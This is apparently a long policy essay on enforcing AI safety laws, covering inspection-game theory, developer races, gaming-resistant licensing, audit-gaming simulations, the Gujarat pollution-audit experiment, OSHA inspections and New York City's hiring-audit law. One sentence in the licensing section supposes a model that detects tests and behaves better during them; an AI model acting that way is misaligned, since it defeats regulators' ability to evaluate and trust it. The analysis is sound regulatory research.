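No cell of this table is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the company runs the test. But if the company always runs the test, the regulator stops inspecting to save $2 million. The company then starts skipping the test, and the regulator resumes inspecting. The only equilibrium is mixed: each side chooses at random, with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

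If the regulator inspects with probability q, a company that skips the test has an expected payoff of 100 − 1,500q, which is zero when q is 1/15, or about 6.7%. If the company skips the test with probability v, a regulator that inspects has an expected payoff of 20v − 2, which is zero when v is 10%. So in equilibrium the regulator inspects about 6.7% of releases and the company skips 10% of its tests.

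If the fine doubles to $3 billion, the inspection rate falls to 3.3%, but the company still skips 10% of its tests, because the regulator doesn't factor in the fine when deciding whether to inspect. Tsebelis (1991), in *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries*, finds that in equilibrium, higher penalties reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. Companies violate less at first, but the regulator notices and inspects less, and violations rise back to their earlier level. Tsebelis uses this argument against economists who had predicted that higher fines would make firms comply more.

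In this game, violations fall only if the regulator's own costs and benefits change. If an inspection cost $1 million instead of $2 million, the company would skip only 5% of its tests. Less effective inspections would increase violations. If each one caught only 32% of violations, as in the audit example, the company would skip about 31%. Cheaper and more accurate tests of AI models could therefore reduce violations even where a higher fine would not.

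The result holds only if the penalty is larger than the saving. With a $1 million fine, the company skips the test whatever the regulator does. Raising the fine to $200 million would change the company's behavior, because it would then have a reason to fear inspection. So the inspection game is not an argument against raising very low fines.

It is less clear how closely real companies and regulators follow the equilibrium. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that the standard solution assumes perfectly rational players who consciously randomize. Tsebelis argues that players who simply switch to whichever choice had the higher payoff last time reach the same equilibrium. But Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game with payoffs from empirical studies and found that harsher punishment may affect offending after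 all. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews laboratory experiments that support part of each view. In them, higher punishment reduces inspection, but offenders also respond to it more than the equilibrium predicts.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies the inspection game to machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. It assumes the auditor already knows the model's relevant characteristics, for example from a public registry. A real regulator would usually know less, so it would probably do worse than the auditor in the paper.

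### Committing to inspections in advance

Tsebelis's result changes if the regulator can bind itself. Suppose it commits to inspecting 7% of releases, chosen at random, regardless of what it finds. A company that skips its test now expects to lose $5 million (100 − 0.07 × 1,500), so it always runs the test. The regulator spends an average of $140,000 per release, against about $133,000 in the mixed equilibrium. The extra spending of about $7,000 per release cuts violations from 10% to zero, because the regulator keeps inspecting even when it finds no violations. A higher fine also becomes useful again, since with a $3 billion fine, inspecting 3.4% of releases would be enough.

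Tsebelis maintains that his equilibrium survives when one side moves first, because police who patrol more than necessary will want to cut back once the public complies. But a regulator that has truly committed itself can't cut back. Game theorists call such commitment "inspector leadership," and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes it as a natural fit for inspection problems. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that announcing the procedure in advance leads to legal behavior under reasonable assumptions, even when inspections can produce false alarms.

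Companies can also exploit a limit on the number of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who must spread a few inspections over a longer period while the other side counts them. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain and is free to violate the rules after the last one. An AI regulator with a budget of two inspections per company per year would have this problem if it used both by June. It could avoid this by deciding at random whether to inspect each release, with no yearly maximum.

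Commitments are also hard to keep. A regulator that deters every violation pays for inspections that find nothing, and those inspections are easy to cut from a budget. *Commitment versus Flexibility* describes the same drawback in pollution control, where strict, uniform enforcement deters polluters but exceeds the ideal amount. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, adds that regulators face political pressure and that courts have trouble telling whether an agency kept a promise to act at random.

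A regulator may still have an indirect way to commit itself to inspections. In Ahmadzadeh's analysis, it commits to holding uninspected firms to a standard so strict that they would rather leave the market. The regulator then gains nothing from those firms unless it inspects them, so its promise to inspect is believable. A rule that kept each new AI model off the market until the regulator had tested it would work similarly. The analysis leaves out fines and assumes that an inspection reveals everything the regulator needs to know, which current tests of AI models can't do.

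Of the frontier AI laws, Illinois's comes closest to a commitment to check in advance, because it requires yearly audits. The European AI Office can evaluate models but decides when to do so, which is closer to the game Tsebelis describes.

### Races between developers

The models described so far have only one company. When there are rivals, a company that runs a check can lose its lead as well as money. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the best-known account of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, which would hurt everyone.

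The safety level each team chooses depends on the number of teams (n), how widely their capabilities vary (μ), and their "enmity" (e). Enmity is 0 if a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), capped at 1, which is full safety.

With μ at 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If two teams' enmity is only 0.5, both choose full safety. When capabilities vary widely, caution is less likely to change who wins, so teams have less to gain from being less cautious.

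Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much caution it would have to give up to win. This is a possible drawback of transparency requirements, since rivals can read a company's system cards too. But in their game nobody can enforce an agreement. If rivals can verify each other's safeguards, the same disclosures might make it easier for all of them to be careful.

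A race also raises the penalty that a regulator needs. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), a study of the drug industry, sets out how large the penalty must be. Suppose a check costs each of two companies $100 million, the expected penalty for skipping it is $150 million, and a company that skips while its rival complies takes $200 million in profit from the rival by reaching the market first. A company without rivals would comply, because the check costs less than the expected penalty. But if the rival complies, skipping earns a company $50 million after the penalty, while complying costs it $100 million. If the rival skips, complying costs $300 million, including the lost profit, while skipping costs only $150 million. In this example, the expected penalty would have to exceed $300 million to make complying the better choice.

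Both companies therefore skip the check and expect to lose $150 million each, though they would lose only $100 million each if both complied. This prisoner's dilemma lasts until the expected penalty exceeds $300 million, which is the cost of the check plus the loss from coming second. Both companies would be better off with a penalty that high, as long as it applied to both. If the regulator could penalize only one of them, that company would still bear the loss from coming second.

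### When the market rewards safety

Caution can make a product more attractive or cheaper to run, but race models assume that it only slows a company down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency suffers reputational damage or fines. Extra safety training reduces these losses, and either the provider or the agency can invest in it.

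Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. By Tsoy's formulas, each of five agencies with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) aims for about 53% more safety data than the industry optimum if doubling the data halves the avoidable accident costs.

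Still, adding competitors doesn't necessarily make products safer. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17%, because each sells less and so gains less from avoiding accidents. The industry optimum is also a low standard, because it is the level best for the companies' profits and ignores harm to customers.

The provider is in a worse position because its investment makes every product built on its model safer, but it has to bargain over fees with each firm and gets back only part of the benefit. It may therefore invest too little. Frontier developers are providers in this sense, and the optimistic result is about their customers. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement never lowers investment, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly, and considers only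 everyday errors and a single provider. Because the model leaves out catastrophes and races between frontier developers, it doesn't contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

In a model by Jon Kleinberg, Hoda Heidari and a coauthor, a weak minimum standard that applies only to the downstream firm can make the product less safe than no standard at all, as the coauthor explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. The provider knows that the downstream firm has to meet the standard, so it may cut its own effort by more than the downstream firm adds. Suitable standards for both firms can raise safety, since each can invest knowing that the other must contribute too, and in some cases both also earn more.

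Tsoy's model doesn't produce this backfiring effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and lack of competition and bargaining. Whether weak rules backfire in practice is therefore unresolved, but the results of both models support placing some duties on the provider, as the frontier laws do.

### Requirements that companies can't game

All these models assume that the regulator can tell a compliant product from a noncompliant one. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator that sees only an AI model's test results can keep noncompliant companies out of the market without also excluding compliant ones. In their scheme, a company pays an entry fee and picks a license from a menu. The license limits what the company may charge, and the limit rises with good test results. A company that knows its AI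 model is noncompliant expects to lose its fee, so it stays out of the market.

They prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if any random mixture of noncompliant models is itself noncompliant. (The set of noncompliant results must also be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.) Many ordinary rules fail the first condition. Suppose a law requires a model to refuse more than 75% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 75% of those about hacking. One model refuses 95% of the biology requests and 65% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so neither complies. But if the company sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, the combined service refuses 80% in both areas and passes, though the company hasn't improved either model.

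The regulator could reject every result that a mixture of bad models might produce, but it would then also reject an honest model that refuses 80% in both areas, because the results look identical. It could instead require an average above 85%, which both bad models and their mixture would fail, but a company could then offset weak safeguards against hacking with strong ones for biology. Checklists are especially prone to mixing, because a set of requirements can be open to it even if each one is sound on its own.

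Singh and colleagues tried their scheme on models that distinguish land birds from waterbirds in photographs. The noncompliant model relied on the background, such as water behind the bird. The compliant company's license grew to the maximum value of 250, while the noncompliant company never recovered its entry fee of 15. The scheme assumes that companies act on expected profit and that the regulator's tests show how the model behaves in normal use. It would fail if a model could detect tests and behave better during them.

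### Gaming continuous monitoring

Regulators can also ask for repeated reports after a model's release, which gives a company many chances to adjust what it reports. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates 12 rounds of reporting on a single measure. The simulated companies were programmed to exaggerate every result by five percentage points, report old figures, choose the best of five defensible estimates, base a report on fewer cases, or exaggerate only when no audit was due. The study compares five ways of auditing these reports.

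All five designs caught a company that exaggerated constantly, and frequent audits caught it sooner. But a company that knew the audit dates in advance escaped all five by reporting honestly on those dates and exaggerating on the others. When the auditor chose the dates at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in every run, whether the company exaggerated constantly or tried to guess the dates.

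Shrinking the sample hid the company's exaggeration because auditors allow for chance. With 1,000 cases, they flagged a gap of more than about three percentage points. With 100 cases, the allowance grew to nearly ten points, which hid the five-point exaggeration, and more frequent audits didn't help. A minimum sample size exposed the smaller sample at the first audit, though it would also flag a company that honestly had few cases to report. When the company exaggerated constantly, auditing every round after a suspicious result halved unaudited misreporting compared with regular audits. It did nothing against a company that was honest on the known audit dates, because the auditor never saw a suspicious result.

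No single design stopped every strategy, so a regulator would probably need both secret dates and a minimum sample size. Burnat and Davidson tested the two separately, on invented data, and gave the auditor the true figure to compare with each report. They also left out costs and penalties, so the simulation can't show which strategies a real company would find worthwhile.

A regulator can keep inspection dates secret and still make the commitment that gives inspections their deterrent effect. For example, it can announce that it will inspect 7% of releases without saying which ones. The Illinois audit, by contrast, is certain to happen, but the developer hires the auditor and will know when it is coming. An auditor could partly make up for this advance notice by examining records from the whole year.

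## Field experiments with auditors and inspectors

Economic models can guide the design of audits and inspections, but field experiments provide the best evidence of whether real companies respond as predicted. In these experiments, some firms were chosen at random to face a different kind of check. Because the chosen firms and the others were alike at the start, any later difference between them is probably due to the checks. The main experiments concern pollution and workplace safety, so their results apply to AI only by analogy.

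### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for highly polluting plants. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Most of the plants in the later experiment were textile factories.

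The written rules for auditors were strict. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but taking and analyzing the required samples at a textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

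The economists and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to these private audits. They placed 233 plants in a treatment group at random, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The treatment had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
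3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a "backcheck," but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Late in the second year the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors. The economists could then compare the auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

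In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which show compliance without attracting attention, for 73% of plants. The backchecks found only 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of the control group's backcheck readings met the standard, compared with about 85% of the readings in the auditors' reports. So roughly 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. In the treatment group, this gap was about 5 percentage points, or about 80% smaller.

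Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at the same time. The same firm reported fewer compliant readings at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the treatment group didn't simply get more honest auditors.

### The effect on pollution

The treatment plants also polluted less. When survey teams measured emissions about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants than at the control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the economists capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give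 reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

The share of readings that met the standard rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have led plants to pollute less only where the regulator was likely to punish them severely.

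The new system also did little about plants that filed no report. Each year, roughly 30% of the plants in the sample didn't file, even though the regulator could close them for it. Some had shut down or disputed that they needed an audit, and others risked closure. The results suggest that the plants that didn't file included especially dirty ones.

### Which part of the package worked

The sample was too small to test the four changes separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted only one of them couldn't count on an 80% fall in false reports.

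Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody rechecked their work, they could take the higher pay and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, even with backchecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples.

The evidence on individual parts of the treatment is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but every treatment plant's auditor became eligible at the same time, so another change that year could also explain the rise. In the control group, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their readings had recently been backchecked, so backchecks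 may have improved accuracy even without random assignment or higher pay.

The economists estimate that the new system costs about $1,300 per plant and has a benefit of about $7,300, but they call these estimates "far from definitive." They also warn that the effects might fade over time, for example if the backcheckers began colluding with auditors.

### Why more inspections achieved little

At the same time, the economists and the regulator tried a simpler reform, sending government inspectors more often. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

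In a working paper on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as those in the control group to be inspected and cited for violating pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, those with emissions five times the limit. The economists would have judged the program a success if they had counted only inspections and citations, but they also had emissions measurements, because the survey for the audit experiment included plants that had received extra inspections.

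The regulator had already been concentrating on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. The extra random visits went mostly to plants with smaller violations, for which penalties were light. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimate that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group. In the final version of the study, they calculate that inspections the regulator targets itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They add that the regulator still had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

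This seems to count against committing to random inspections, which works well in the inspection game. But in that game every violator an inspector catches pays a large penalty, while in Gujarat most violators risked little. Random visits are also less useful to a regulator that already has a fair idea of where the worst violations are. An AI regulator with less experience might not have that knowledge. It could send most of its inspectors to the developers it suspects and choose the remaining inspections at random, so that no company could be sure it wouldn't be inspected.

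### Workplace safety inspections

Random inspections seem to have worked better in California workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. By those figures, the average injury cost about 19% less, so the inspections may have prevented serious injuries in particular. The researchers found no loss of sales or jobs.

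The injury data came from the workers' compensation system, according to HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs*. The data therefore didn't depend on what inspectors found or what a company chose to publish, but an employer can still affect such data by discouraging workers from filing claims.

The same researchers later did a much larger study of a federal program. Between 2001 and 2010, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to decide which high-injury workplaces to inspect, and the study covered 13,251 of them. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports that selection for inspection reduced injuries that caused days away from work by 3% over four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, and among those the reduction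 was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent about $4,250 for each injury prevented.

These results narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). They may also understate the effect of inspections, since OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. OSHA's injury counts rely on logs that employers keep. An inspection could prompt an employer to record fewer injuries, or to record them more fully, which would hide part of a real improvement.

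The two studies counted different injuries under different programs, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the federal study was far larger, and its estimate of 3% to 4% is probably the better guide to the effect of a routine inspection.

### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

The new AI laws leave the choice and payment of auditors much as they were in Gujarat before the experiment.

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
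|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit required? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company that wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The plant | Central fund | The developer | The company may pay |
| How is the fee set? | Negotiation | Flat fee that covers costs | Negotiation, but not tied to the result | Under SB 813, market rates not tied to the result |
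| Does anyone routinely recheck the auditor's work? | No | Yes, 20% of readings | No such requirement | No such requirement |
| Does accuracy raise the auditor's pay? | No | Yes, in the second year | No | No |

The Illinois Act improves on the old Gujarat system in one respect, because it prohibits making an auditor's payment depend on a favorable report. But an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat made plants change auditors after three years, while the audit section of the Illinois Act doesn't limit how long a company can keep the same auditor.

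Levi and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins, to find and fix problems early. But a trial would also show a company how strict an auditor is before it hires one for the official audit.

California's SB 813 lets auditors charge "reasonable market rates." In Gujarat the market rate was too low to pay for an honest audit, because plants were buying a favorable report and had no reason to pay for real measurements. Rates for AI audits could be too low for the same reason if companies mainly want a certificate.

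California is stricter than Illinois about which auditors can keep working. Under SB 813, its procedures for revoking recognition must consider material misrepresentations in audit reports, according to the text on GovBuddy. However, licensed accountants can be exempt from some of AB 1405's independence rules, according to the digest on CalMatters. Gujarat's regulator could also decertify dishonest auditors, but false reports were still common. A regulator seldom learns which reports are false unless someone rechecks them.

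Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat design by assigning auditors from the organizations that California recognizes and paying them from a levy on developers. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois's emergency management agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. The legislature would still have to amend the law, which requires each developer to hire its own auditor.

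Companies would probably resist such a change. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor directly. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of financial auditors when Congress rewrote the rules in 2002, but Congress did not require it.

### Would the Gujarat design work for AI?

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, while only a few companies train frontier models. This probably strengthens the case for assigning auditors, because an auditor with only five possible clients loses a fifth of the market by offending one. Duflo and colleagues point out that reputation can keep auditors honest in a concentrated market, but add that recent American experience suggests it isn't enough without oversight. A small market also helps the regulator, who will notice if one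 of five companies doesn't file a report.

With so few companies, however, it would be hard to tell whether a reform had worked. The OSHA study covered over 13,000 workplaces, and even that was too few to establish a 3% effect with confidence. Each AI developer produces many test results, so a regulator could instead randomize which results it rechecks. This would show how often auditors' reports are wrong, though not whether the models had become safer.

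A bigger difficulty is that AI has no agreed measure comparable to a pollution reading. Backchecks worked because two teams could sample the same pipe by the same method and compare the numbers. Some parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. A second auditor can look up whether a company ran a promised test before release. Retesting a saved copy of a model may be easier than retesting wastewater, which can change between visits.

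Two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to write what they expected the other to write. Paying bonuses only for facts that a second auditor can confirm, and publishing disagreements about the rest, would be safer.

Expertise is also scarcer in AI. The colleges that did the backchecks in Gujarat did not compete for audits of the plants, so they had no clients there to please. Many of the people who could check an AI audit work for developers, or may hope to. A flat fee high enough to cover a thorough audit would help, and in Gujarat more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed. Training new experts takes time, but rechecking a fifth of the results takes far fewer people than repeating every audit. Longer assignments would also save effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest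 assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's books, and a developer's internal systems probably take at least as long to learn.

Assigned auditors would still depend on the company for access. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day, but the backcheckers came unannounced and could take their own samples. Because an Illinois developer can keep the audit materials on its premises, a second auditor would have to ask the company for the same files, and the company would then know what was under review and have time to prepare. The law could prevent this by requiring the developer to preserve an exact copy of everything it showed the first auditor and to give a backchecker access to that copy without notice.

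## Statistical studies of compliance

Field experiments like the one in Gujarat need a regulator that is willing to randomize its own checks, and few are. Researchers more often wait until a disclosure rule is in force and count how many firms comply. These counts cover far more firms than an experiment can, but they are easy to misread because a firm that publishes nothing may be breaking the law or may have nothing to disclose.

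### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest precedent for the new AI laws, because it requires companies to have an AI system audited and to publish the result. It was enacted in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool," such as software that scores résumés, to hire or promote people in the city. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three main duties. The employer must hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day.

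The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The women's selection rate is 40% and the men's is 50%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies with the law by publishing that figure, though the employer may be violating other laws against discrimination.

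The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Outsiders can't see how an employer weights its criteria. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35%, and experience 25%, the law applies. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, even though the software is the same and still matters a great deal.

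### What a missing audit means

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for these audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

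Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document. Not all of them imply that the employer broke the law, so the missing documents don't show that 95% of the employers did.

| Possible explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
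| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and kept the results private | Yes |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." The public can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because nobody knows how many the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, but only 9% if it covered 200.

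When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. This isn't necessarily circumvention, since an employer that gives up biased software has done what the law's supporters wanted, though nobody audits the people who screen the applicants instead.

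The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, and perhaps most, tools on the market score below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

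An employer with bad results has a financial reason to hide them. Failing to post an audit for a year costs at most $547,500 in fines, at $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiffs. The city can impose a fine only if it discovers that an audit is missing, whereas any plaintiff's lawyer can read a posted one. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad results for this reason, but it would explain why few audits were published and why those few had favorable figures.

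Their sample consisted mainly of employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about jobs that don't require a degree. The law was also only a few months old at the time. But a longer search had similar results. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applications, although much of it may fall outside the law.

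A published audit can also be less informative than it looks, partly because it leaves out the many applicants who don't state their race or sex. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex and none of them advanced. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 150, and the impact ratio would be 0.53 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule. The city's rules allow such gaps, so the employer may have done nothing wrong. The rules also let auditors exclude some historical data, such as particular time periods, as long as they disclose the choice (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

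### The audit of the enforcers

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department had received few complaints, was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

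In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. His auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Job applicants also rarely know whether software rejected them, so few would have reason to complain even if the hotline worked. The small number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers comply.

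The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. If all 17 are real, the department detected about 6% of the violations. The department hadn't used its own workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

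The department chose all 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published an audit, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller's comparison therefore shows how poorly the department checked employers that had made some effort, but it does not cover the far larger number that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller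 concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.

### Where Local Law 144 stands now

New York City's Local Law 144 remains in force, and the city now has more capacity to enforce it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department enforcing the law had gained funding, staff and a new research and analytics division under Samuel Levine, who became commissioner early that year. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools but mentions no penalty under the law. The city council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

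In a speech at Berkeley, published as *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), Levine rejected the idea that "more disclosure or so-called transparency tools" can solve large imbalances of power, and argued for simple, enforceable rules such as a minimum wage. Connecticut's new law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but requires only notices, not bias audits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Courts may still consider an employer's voluntary testing when someone sues for discrimination.

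### Clinical trial results

The American duty to report clinical trial results avoids much of the null compliance problem. Under the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, the sponsor of a covered trial of a drug or medical device must enter it in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Registration is due within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and summary results are due within 12 months of collecting the final data on the trial's main outcome (*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, 2025). Because the registry lists each trial before anyone knows the results, outsiders can see which results are missing.

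*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors reported results on time for 41% of the trials and late for another 23%. The remaining 36% had no results by the end of the study. The median trial reported 424 days after completion, or 59 days late.

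Sponsors faced little risk of being penalized under the law. The government did not gain the power to fine them until a 2016 rule, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, and had not fined anyone by then.

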